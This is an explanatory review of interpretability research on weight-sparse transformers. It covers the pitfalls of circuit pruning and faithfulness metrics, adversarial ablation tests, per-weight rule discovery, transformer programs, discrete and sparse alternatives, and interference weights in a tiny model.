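Pruning can find a circuit for a task that the model never learned. In the ordinary pronoun task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the target words to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes the sentences nonsense. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability of about 95%. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. But pruning can choose from a great many circuits. With 10,000 nodes, for example, there are about 10⁸⁷ ways to pick 30.

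This exact failure can't affect the circuits that Gao and colleagues found, because their full models could already do the tasks. But the failure still shows that a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence of a mechanism in the model.

A circuit may also leave out something the model relies on. One of Drori's pronoun circuits uses a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's queries or keys, so in the circuit the head attends evenly to all the tokens. The circuit still works because the remaining values are large at names and close to zero at other words. Suppose there are eight tokens, and the value is 4 at a female name, -4 at a male name and 0 elsewhere. The average is then 0.5 or -0.5, and its sign gives the gender. Someone who read only the circuit would miss the step in which the full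 model locates the name.

Some nodes have a different meaning in a circuit than in the full model. One node has negative activations on female names in its circuit but positive activations on male names in the full model. This change is fairly mild, since the node apparently separates the genders in the same direction both times. In its circuit, another node detects the gender of the first name in the sentence and adjusts the score of "him" to match, but in the full model its activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name. A third node distinguishes questions from other sentences in the circuit but not in the full model. Nodes can change like this because their activations depend on earlier nodes, and pruning removes most of those.

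Drori's last result concerns prompts of a kind that the pruning program hadn't seen. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. The two names in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so two rules fit them equally well:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

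If the first name is Rita and the second is Mia, the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". The full model was right 89% of the time when the names' genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same. It can't have relied mainly on the second rule, which gives the wrong answer for every same-gender prompt. Drori then pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits used the second rule and scored close to 0% on same-gender prompts.

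Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably fix this case. But in general, a researcher would have to know in advance which prompts separate a right explanation from a wrong one. A researcher who pruned this model only once could have found either circuit, and couldn't have told from the loss which one it was.

### How a circuit can get the right answer in the wrong way

The usual scores don't detect most of these problems. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the standard definitions of two such scores. A circuit's "faithfulness" is its performance as a share of the full model's, after subtracting from both the performance that remains when every node is removed. Its "completeness" is the same share for the model without the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Faithfulness measures only whether the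 circuit is sufficient to reproduce the full model's performance, so a circuit that uses the wrong rule can still score 1.

Removing nodes that cancel each other can give a circuit a misleading score. Suppose three nodes affect the model's score for the right answer. Node K adds 1, node A adds 4 and node B subtracts 4, for a total of 1. Without A and B the total is still 1, so K alone looks like the whole circuit. But removing only A changes the total to -3, and removing only B changes it to 5, so the circuit leaves out two nodes that matter to the full model.

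Pruning can also remove nodes that lower the right answer's score, and the circuit then does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Korznikov and colleagues saw this in some circuits from their model with sparse activations. Some of their circuits were also sufficient for a prediction but not necessary. Removing a 20-neuron circuit cut the probability of the predicted token at least fivefold in 11 of 16 cases, but in some of the others much of the probability remained, which suggests that other neurons support the same prediction.

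Another misleading effect comes from normalization, which divides a vector by a measure of its overall size. For example, imagine a final residual stream with only two coordinates, one for the right answer and one for everything else. If the full model produces (5, 12), the length is 13, and dividing by it leaves 0.38 for the right answer. If a circuit keeps only a fifth of the answer's signal but removes even more of everything else, leaving (1, 1), the length is 1.41 and the right answer gets 0.71, which is more than it gets in the full model.

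Drori found that pruning did shrink the final vectors. To remove the effect, Drori made the pruned model divide by the sizes from the full model, and the circuits needed for a given loss became much larger. In the wider of two models, these circuits also did better on same-gender prompts, but in the narrower one they did worse. Fixing the scale is therefore not a complete solution. (Drori tuned the pruning settings once per model, so good or bad luck in the tuning could explain part of this difference.)

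In the original study, Gao and colleagues gave their circuits similar help by fitting a scale and a shift to the final scores after pruning, because the raw probabilities were often badly calibrated. They write that it is unclear whether this is principled.

### Choosing what to remove can replace training

Experiments on networks with random weights gave Drori a further reason to worry. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained small image classifiers, then returned the weights that had ended up large to their random starting values and set the rest to zero. Without further training, a network treated this way recognized nearly 40% of handwritten digits. An ordinary untrained network recognizes about 10%, which is no better than guessing.

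Better masks raised accuracy much more. When Zhou and colleagues kept only large weights whose sign had stayed the same during training, accuracy on digits reached 80%. It reached 86% when they also set each remaining weight in a layer to α or -α, keeping its sign. This made the network ternary, since the removed weights were 0. The signs came from the random initialization, and training only determined which weights to keep. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure gave 41%.

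These masks contain information from ordinary training, but later methods learned the mask directly without training the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues report in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) that an earlier method of this kind reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that theirs matched a dense network's performance. This work led to the conjecture, described in *Slot Machines* (2021), that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained one.

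The experiments show that a search over what to remove can create an ability the network didn't have, so good performance after pruning is not enough to show that the full model had the same mechanism. The circuits found in trained models may still be real. A mask over weights keeps or removes each connection separately, whereas a circuit mask selects whole nodes, perhaps a few dozen, so the search has far less freedom to create something new.

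### What to put in place of a removed node

Drori blames the pruning method for these failures and says they are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Part of the problem may be that Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages.

When researchers remove a node, they still have to choose a number to send to the nodes that take its output. If the removed node's activation is normally between 5 and 7, zero is outside the range those nodes usually receive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is therefore arbitrary and lists some alternatives. Researchers can use the node's average activation, its activation on another input, or the constant that gives the lowest loss.

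Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but now thinks averages might have given more faithful ones. A commenter on the post had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, so the effect on size may depend on the models.

The choice of what replaces the activations of removed parts can change a study's conclusions as well as its circuit sizes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), when the replacements came from other inputs, circuits seemed slightly specialized for the range of inputs used to find them. When the replacements were averages, this advantage was no longer statistically significant. When they were zeros, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed.

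Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits aren't fully faithful by a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, performance shouldn't suffer when a researcher replaces any supposedly irrelevant node's activation with one from random text, or swaps any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing. The circuits pass the swapping test for some tasks but not others. In early experiments, replacing activations with random ones was a much harder test to pass than replacing them with averages.

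They still defend freezing nodes at their averages. Doing so may push the model outside its normal range, but they expect this to harm performance much more often than it helps, so it should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. This would be a good argument if someone chose the nodes at random, but a pruning program searches for nodes whose removal helps, so it will tend to find the cases where freezing improves performance.

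Replacing activations with their averages does have an advantage over swapping them between paired prompts. In the task of tracking a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations never changes the name and would miss the part of the circuit that copies it.

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found also pass the test of necessity. This rules out circuits that the model doesn't need, but a necessary node may still do something different in the full model. Drori tried a related check, ranking nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed on its own. Every circuit Drori looked at missed many of the top 20 or so nodes. But the missing nodes often had no clear meaning and may only keep activations in their normal range, so Drori isn't convinced that the ranking is a good test either.

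### Letting an adversary choose

Another commenter on Drori's post, who works on splitting models' weights into simpler parts, proposed a stricter test. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, a second optimization program, called an adversary, searches for the combination of other nodes whose removal raises the loss most. In the example with nodes K, A and B, the adversary would remove A but not B. The total would fall to -3, exposing the flaw in the circuit that contains only K. A milder version of the test removes random subsets of the nodes.

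In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied both versions to an ordinary dense model with 67 million weights. They split the weights into thousands of simple parts, then looked for the parts responsible for individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" for two circuits, depending on what is done to the parts outside each circuit.

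| Pruning method | Parts kept | All others removed | Others partly removed at random | Adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit passes the usual test and outperforms the full model, but it fails completely against the adversary. Random removal is too weak a test to reveal the problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues pruned with random removal instead, they got a 14-part circuit, and the adversary again reduced the probability to below 0.0005.

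The small circuit captures some of the model's real computation, since its six parts are nearly the same as the most influential ones in the larger circuit. It also gives the right answer when "lady" replaces "princess" in the prompt. But it leaves out most of the parts that affect the prediction, including those that make other words less likely. So a circuit can pass a test on a slightly different prompt and still be incomplete.

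In a second example, the usual test misses a dependence that the full model clearly has. The full model gives the closing bracket in "< u , v >" a probability of 0.547. Removing the output of the layer 1 attention module at the token before the bracket lowers this to 0.015. In the pruned circuit, the probability stays at about 1 when the same parts are removed along with everything outside the circuit. With an adversary, it falls to 0.021, much as in the full model.

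The figure of 150 parts depends partly on the adversary's strength, and it is unclear how strong the adversary should be. A strong enough one can add up tiny effects from thousands of unused parts and break even a good explanation. The adversary in these tests took only four optimization steps. In a separate test across the whole model, 20 steps disturbed the predictions moderately and 160 steps ruined them. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer, but suggest requiring only as much robustness as people will need in practice.

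Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between weight-sparse and dense models using an adversarial test. Drori called for this kind of follow-up, which would find a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning program to satisfy it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the 16-fold difference in circuit size is a result about circuits that are sufficient for a behavior. These may not be the circuits the models use, since, as Sheng and Fu argue, more than one circuit can preserve the same behavior.

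Two of the circuits that Gao and colleagues explained by hand have better support. The bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned model made. The string circuit's output channel kept its meaning on ordinary code, a kind of check that some of Drori's nodes fail.

### Removing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid searching for circuits altogether in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They remove a single weight and leave the rest of the model intact, so the removed parts can't cancel each other. They then ask whether a short rule can describe when that weight matters. The method has four steps:

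1. Run the model on a body of text with and without the weight, and measure how much the next-token predictions change at each token.
2. Collect the passages around the tokens that account for 90% of the total change.
3. Show them to a language model, which writes 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a short Python function that is true or false at any given token.
4. Score the rules and keep the best one.

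The score depends on putting the weight back in some places and not others. Let L be the model's normal loss and D the amount by which the loss rises when the weight is removed everywhere. Then

recovery = 1 - (loss with the weight restored only where the rule is true - L) / D

inverse = 1 - (loss with the weight restored only where the rule is false - L) / D

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 - inverse, and the weight counts as interpretable if the score is at least 0.75.

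Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing a weight raises it to 2.3410, an increase D of 0.0010. Restoring the weight only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, which removes 0.0009 of the increase, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule is false lowers the loss to 2.3408, which removes 0.0002, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, so the weight passes.

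A rule that was always true would have perfect recovery and inverse but would be uninformative, so a rule is allowed to be true for at most half of the tokens. A rule that picked half of the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

The rule for one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model is true when the current token is "import" or "from". The rule's recovery is 100% and its inverse is 0%, so all of the weight's measurable effect comes from those two tokens.

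### How many weights have a rule

A rule might fit the text it came from without describing the weight. To check for this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule on text that hadn't been used to write or select it. For their strictest measure, the robust rate, they scored each rule on ten new samples of text and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights, all from MLP layers, that passed each test.

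| Model | Original text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models' advantage grows as the test gets stricter. Drori's sparse model has less than twice the dense model's rate on the original text, but more than six times its robust rate. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights was stable from sample to sample. In Pythia, only 47% was stable, so about half of the apparent differences between weights came from the choice of text.

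The comparison between Drori's two models shows an advantage for sparse training, and it doesn't use the pruning method that Drori criticized. This supports Drori's view, in the dispute about circuits, that the pruning was at fault.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 12% to 31% for the share of weights in sparse models that have a single short description. This range matches none of the columns in the table, and the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates for one new sample, which are 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The paper also reports that roughly a quarter of the high-impact weights in sparse models are robustly interpretable. For nonzero weights in general, the robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are the best figures because they are the least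 likely to reflect a lucky sample.

Weights in a sparse model also tend to have larger effects, which makes them easier to test. Removing a typical weight from a dense model changes the loss so little that noise can hide the change. This difference in effect size could explain some of the gap between sparse and dense models, but probably not all of it, since the sparse models also did better in a comparison of weights with similar-sized effects.

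The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules. Across four such models, they differed by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more rules. Sparse models ranked above dense ones with all four, so this ranking is better established than any of the percentages.

### What the rules leave out

A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight does. The "import" rule identifies the words at which removing the weight changes the model's predictions. It doesn't specify which predictions change, or how the weight works with others to change them.

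Rules for several of a neuron's input weights can still show more than a label for the neuron itself. In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights' rules pick out one-digit numbers, and others pick out two- or three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Among its 20 most influential input weights, some raise its activation on those verbs, and others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed". A list of the neuron's strongest activations would show only the combined effect of its weights.

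Most nonzero weights remain unexplained, about 85% in the Python model and 90% in Drori's sparse model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations, but they count the zeros as explained. If 990 of every 1,000 weights are zero, robust explanations for 15% of the other 10 add only 1.5 to the total. By the same count, a ternary model with 42% zeros would be 42% interpretable even if none of its nonzero weights had been explained.

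Some of the unexplained weights may have simple roles that the rules can't express. The rules test for particular tokens within a few words of each other, so they can't easily express that a phrase refers to a person or that the text is inside a long quotation. Limiting what a rule could use made a large difference for one weight in the string-closing circuit, where the best rule that used only the current token scored -0.98 and a rule that could also use the eight tokens before it scored 0.83. Other weights may have effects too small to measure, or may serve several unrelated purposes. The study doesn't establish how many of the unexplained weights belong to each group.

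## Are there other routes to readable computation than restricting weights?

Even in weight-sparse models, most nonzero weights have no tested explanation, and the models need far more computation than dense ones. Some researchers instead restrict the signals that pass between a network's parts. Others leave the network dense and look for better units in which to describe it.

### Transformers that convert to Python

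Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that a computer can convert exactly into Python code. The residual stream in these networks is a list of named variables, each with a small number of possible values. Every module writes its output to its own new variable.

An attention head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and has a table that pairs each query value with one key value. At each token, the head finds the nearest token with the matching key and copies that token's value into a new variable. An MLP is a lookup table. If it reads two variables with eight possible values each, the table has 64 rows. During training, the network uses a mixture of the options for each choice, and the mixture gradually sharpens until one option remains.

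In one task, the network reads a string such as "b3c4a3c" and has to give the number that followed the last letter earlier on, which here is 4. The learned program uses two heads:

1. The first head copies the previous token to each position, so the position of the 4 now also holds a "c".
2. At the final "c", the second head finds the position with the copied "c" and returns the token there, which is 4.

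The program got every test example right. The two heads form an induction head, which ordinary transformers also learn, but here a person can read the mechanism in the code. The code is also a faithful explanation by construction, because it computes the same function as the network.

The restriction makes harder tasks difficult to learn. The programs scored above 99% on five of seven small algorithmic tasks. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the programs did much worse than standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The code can also be long. A program that sorts up to eight tokens has about 300 lines, not counting the weights of its final layer, and it combines many partial rules. For example, one head checks for a 1 at early positions and a 4 at later ones. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such programs can be complicated and unintuitive.

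Readable code can expose mistakes that ordinary tests miss. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) examined a program that counts how often each number appears in a list. It scored 100% on a sample of test lists but returned six for a list of seven 4s. The code counted to seven correctly, but seven was never an answer in the training data, so the final layer had no label for it. The researchers added larger counts to the training data and retrained five models. All five were correct on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven numbers, where each number has six possible values.

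Another program was harder to explain. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have returned 4, 3, 1, in order of frequency, but it returned 4, 4, 1. The code counted the 4s correctly. The final layer then multiplied this count by a different decimal weight for each possible answer. For second place, this lowered the score of 3 by 8.58 and the score of 4 by only 1.45. Without the count, 3 would have won by 15.89 to 15.80. Lee and colleagues could trace this mistake but could not work out how the program ranked numbers in general. A program with discrete steps can therefore still be unreadable if it ends with a large weighted sum.

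They also found the usual accuracy scores can make these programs look better than they are. The best addition program from standard training got 75.1% of output tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. Changes to training, including a better balance of long and short numbers, raised accuracy on complete answers to 76.3%. Making the choices discrete can also destroy a good solution. Partway through training, one addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right while it was still mixing options, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2%.

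### Networks with discrete activations

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) made the activations of existing networks discrete. They added codebooks, which are learned lists of vectors called codes, to the attention heads, the MLPs or both. Each codebook replaces the current activation vector with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction, so a reader only has to know which k codes are on. They fine-tuned each network to work with its codebooks, using the straight-through estimator.

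The first test of this method used sequences from a simple machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to ten others. The network's MLP layers had only 128 neurons each, fewer than the 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. With one code active per codebook, individual codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing the MLP codes for one state with those for another made the network's predictions match the new state almost entirely.

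With these clear codes, the network produced valid transitions between states only 63.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% before the codebooks were added. Allowing 128 active codes per codebook raised this to 95.8%, but a reader would then have to interpret 128 codes at once.

Performance also fell substantially in a language model with 410 million weights. With eight codes active for each attention head, its loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same loss as that of an ordinary model with 160 million weights. But the codes gave useful control over the model. When Tamkin and colleagues activated the codes for football, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%.

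### What on-off features gain and lose

SAE features, unlike codes, can be active to different degrees, and many have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature that activates strongly on the documentation inside Python code and weakly on all sorts of text. They tried to solve this by allowing features only the values 0 and 1.

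Most of their tests used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The researchers scored each feature by how well a language model could predict its activity from a written description. On average, on-off features scored at least as well as ordinary ones. The language model under study stayed the same, but on-off transcoders approximated it less accurately. The model's loss rose more when an on-off transcoder replaced an MLP than when an ordinary one did.

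The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues gave more weight to more frequently active features. Some on-off features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no recognizable meaning, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suggest that information once carried by weak activations had moved into these frequent features, and that some polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate.

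A model may also need graded signals. For example, it would take several on-off features to carry the same information as the bracket circuit's graded depth signal.

### Sparse attention added after training

Restricting which tokens can exchange information costs much less. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a gate between each pair of tokens in each attention head. A gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open depends on the query and the key:

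P(open) = 1 / (1 + e^(-q·k))

A closed gate sets the attention between the two tokens to exactly zero. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target. If the loss is above the target, the procedure puts more emphasis on prediction, and if the loss is below it, the procedure closes more gates.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. On 64-token texts, that is fewer than ten links per head on average. OLMo-7B, with 7 billion weights, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. It scored close to the original model on standard benchmarks.

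Circuits became smaller too. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, 9 heads in the sparse model accounted for 90% of the preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the other tasks, circuits in the two sparse models had between 5.4 and 97 times fewer links. Draye and colleagues tried replacing the removed parts with zeros and with averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, so these circuits are open to the same doubts about faithfulness as those in weight-sparse models.

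The method makes it easier to see where information moves, but not what the information is. The weights stay dense, and nothing limits how many features can share an MLP neuron. The experiments also didn't include tasks that need attention to many tokens at once.

### Small circuits in ordinary models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges one reason for restricting a network, the belief that behavior in a dense model involves too many neurons to study directly. The study tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights, made verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, the model should prefer "like" to "likes".

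About 200 MLP neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both sufficiency and necessity. A circuit made of SAE features needs about as many units.

The researchers give two reasons why earlier work missed such small circuits. First, it usually measured an MLP's outputs, which mix all its neurons, instead of the neurons' own activations. Circuits made of outputs were about 100 times larger. Second, the usual way of estimating a neuron's importance is noisy in deep models. The researchers instead hold the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for a given input, so that the neurons' effects add up in a simple way.

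They then traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their program found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. But changing the strength of the group for the general idea of a state never changed the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

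This is good evidence that some neurons in a dense model have readable roles, but the explanation covers only 23 of the 257 neurons. According to the study, a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The number of connections is a bigger obstacle. In the agreement task, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach a sufficiency score above 80%, while the string-closing circuit in the weight-sparse model has 9. The study therefore weakens the case for using sparse weights to reduce the number of neurons in a circuit, but leaves the case for using them to reduce the number of connections largely intact.

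### Splitting dense weights into simpler pieces

A dense matrix sometimes has a simple description. Suppose 100 inputs all raise the same 100 outputs by the same amount. The matrix needs 10,000 nonzero weights, but a single intermediate unit needs only 200 connections, 100 from the inputs and 100 to the outputs.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for such units in trained models. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. For typical activations h, the method minimizes

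average of ‖hW - hAB‖²

while limiting the number of nonzero entries in A and B. Each intermediate unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B.

Replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2 this way took a few thousand tokens, while training a transcoder of similar accuracy took about a million. The resulting circuits also needed fewer connections than the transcoder's to reach the same sufficiency and necessity scores, and this also held for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. But counting connections favors this method, because a transcoder's features usually connect to almost every input and output.

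Errors add up when the method replaces every matrix. After Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, its loss was 3.90. Adjusting the remaining nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44. A model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained to be sparse from the start, reached about the same loss (3.45), but its training used more than 100 times as much text as the decomposition and adjustment combined.

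That comparison involved only mild sparsity. Both models had about 27 million nonzero weights in these matrices, roughly a third as many as a dense model, whereas Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep one weight in a thousand. The adjusted model also differs slightly from the original, so an explanation of one might not hold for the other. In a task about comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues found number-related meanings for four of six leading units, but they warn that units can interact and may not each have a single meaning.

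Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition also expresses each matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes another, but these directions can involve every coordinate. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter at each token. Training rewards using few pieces and subjects the rest to the random and adversarial removals described earlier.

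Their model had about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token needed 205. Many pieces seem to have clear roles, including some in attention that work across several heads. But running the model with only the pieces judged important raised its loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. Some pieces also seemed to have two unrelated roles, one for positive inputs and one for negative, much like the shared neurons in small networks.

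### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues combine the two approaches by training a weight-sparse model to imitate an existing dense one. They connect the models with bridges, one before each attention module and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

Training has two aims besides ordinary next-token prediction. The encoder and decoder should each accurately predict one model's activations from the other's. The models should also be interchangeable partway through a computation. To encourage this, the training program runs one model up to some layer, passes the activations through a bridge, finishes in the other model, and penalizes any difference from the dense model's normal output.

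If the bridges work, a change that makes sense in the sparse model should have the expected effect in the dense one. The researchers tested this with two four-layer models. In the first example, the prompt opened a string with a double quotation mark, and one channel in the sparse model indicated the type of mark. The researchers moved that channel's value towards its value for a single mark and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

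The second example used the fact that a line of Python beginning "while True" ends with a colon, whereas "return True" ends with a new line. A channel in the sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which need a colon. The researchers gave the model a "return True" line and moved this channel towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first example.

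These results show that the bridges can find directions in the dense model that control its behavior. They don't show that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark in the same steps as the sparse one. The researchers also chose both channels by hand. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake in the dense model.

Bridges could reduce how much sparse training is needed, though that training would still take a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow range of important behavior, such as deception or refusing requests.

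### Is the underlying computation sparse?

All these methods would work best if a dense model were a compressed version of a larger, sparser network. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at the AI company Anthropic looked for that sparser network inside a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights.

They described the model by its virtual weights, which measure the direct effect of one meaningful unit on another. For example, the current token writes 256 numbers to the residual stream, and each possible next token has 256 weights that read from it. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the virtual weight between the tokens, which is how much the current token directly raises or lowers the next token's score.

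A vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives about 16.8 million virtual weights of this kind, but only about 2.1 million real weights determine them. Adding the connections that involve attention and the MLP, which the researchers described with transcoder features, brings the total to about 331 million. Training can't set so many virtual weights independently, so some are side effects of others and either do nothing or make predictions worse. The researchers call these interference weights.

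In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on the output makes the prediction worse. It usually does little harm because other signals lower the score of "utions". The direct path from the current token favors " Mrs", attention favors "ely" and the MLP favors "ATION", but the model still predicts "E" correctly because only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three.

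Turner and colleagues measured two properties of virtual weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much removing it would change the model's predictions. Its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss, so removing a harmful weight would lower the loss. The "utions" weight is harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

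A large weight can also mislead because something else cancels it, as in a dense final layer. One feature in the model is active at line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text. Attention supplies a nearly opposite position signal, and the two add up to a roughly constant value. A reader who saw only the large weights might wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. Attention also signals that the text is code, both at line breaks and at other blank spaces. Strong negative weights from the other spaces keep the feature off there.

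The researchers next removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats (the usual unit of loss for language models), which is about a 1% rise in perplexity. Removing 85% raised it by a little under 0.1 nats. Most virtual weights therefore barely affect the model's predictions.

But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, or 17 times as many as the original model has. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights were helpful on average, which would mean about 158 million in the full model. Many of these help very little, but keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would still take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, nearly three times the original number of weights.

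If 2.9 million real weights produce 158 million helpful connections, the average weight must take part in many of them, so reading a dense model one weight at a time probably can't work well. Describing the connections between clear features avoids that problem, but leaves more connections to explain than there were weights. A reader also has to measure what each connection does on real text, because the connection's size is a poor guide to its effect.

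Virtual weights can take many values even when the real weights are binary. If one unit writes +1 or -1 to each of 256 channels and another reads each channel with +1 or -1, their virtual weight is a sum of 256 terms and can be any even number from -256 to 256. With random signs, about 95% of such sums would be nonzero, with a typical size of 16. With sparse weights, if one unit writes to 8 randomly chosen channels out of 2,048 and another reads from 8 chosen the same way, there is about a 97% chance that they share no channel, which makes their virtual weight exactly zero. Trained weights aren't random, but the comparison shows why sparsity can prevent interference that binary weights allow.

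The study doesn't rule out a simpler description of the dense model, because it covers one tiny model and some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking the virtual weights would help much, but they think a different basis (choice of units) might. For example, the model may group tokens by properties such as language or part of speech, and tokens that end words may lead to tokens that begin new ones. Describing this token by token takes a connection for every pair, while using one unit per group would take far fewer. Turner and colleagues also expect similar interference between the pieces found by parameter decomposition, because those pieces also communicate through the residual stream.
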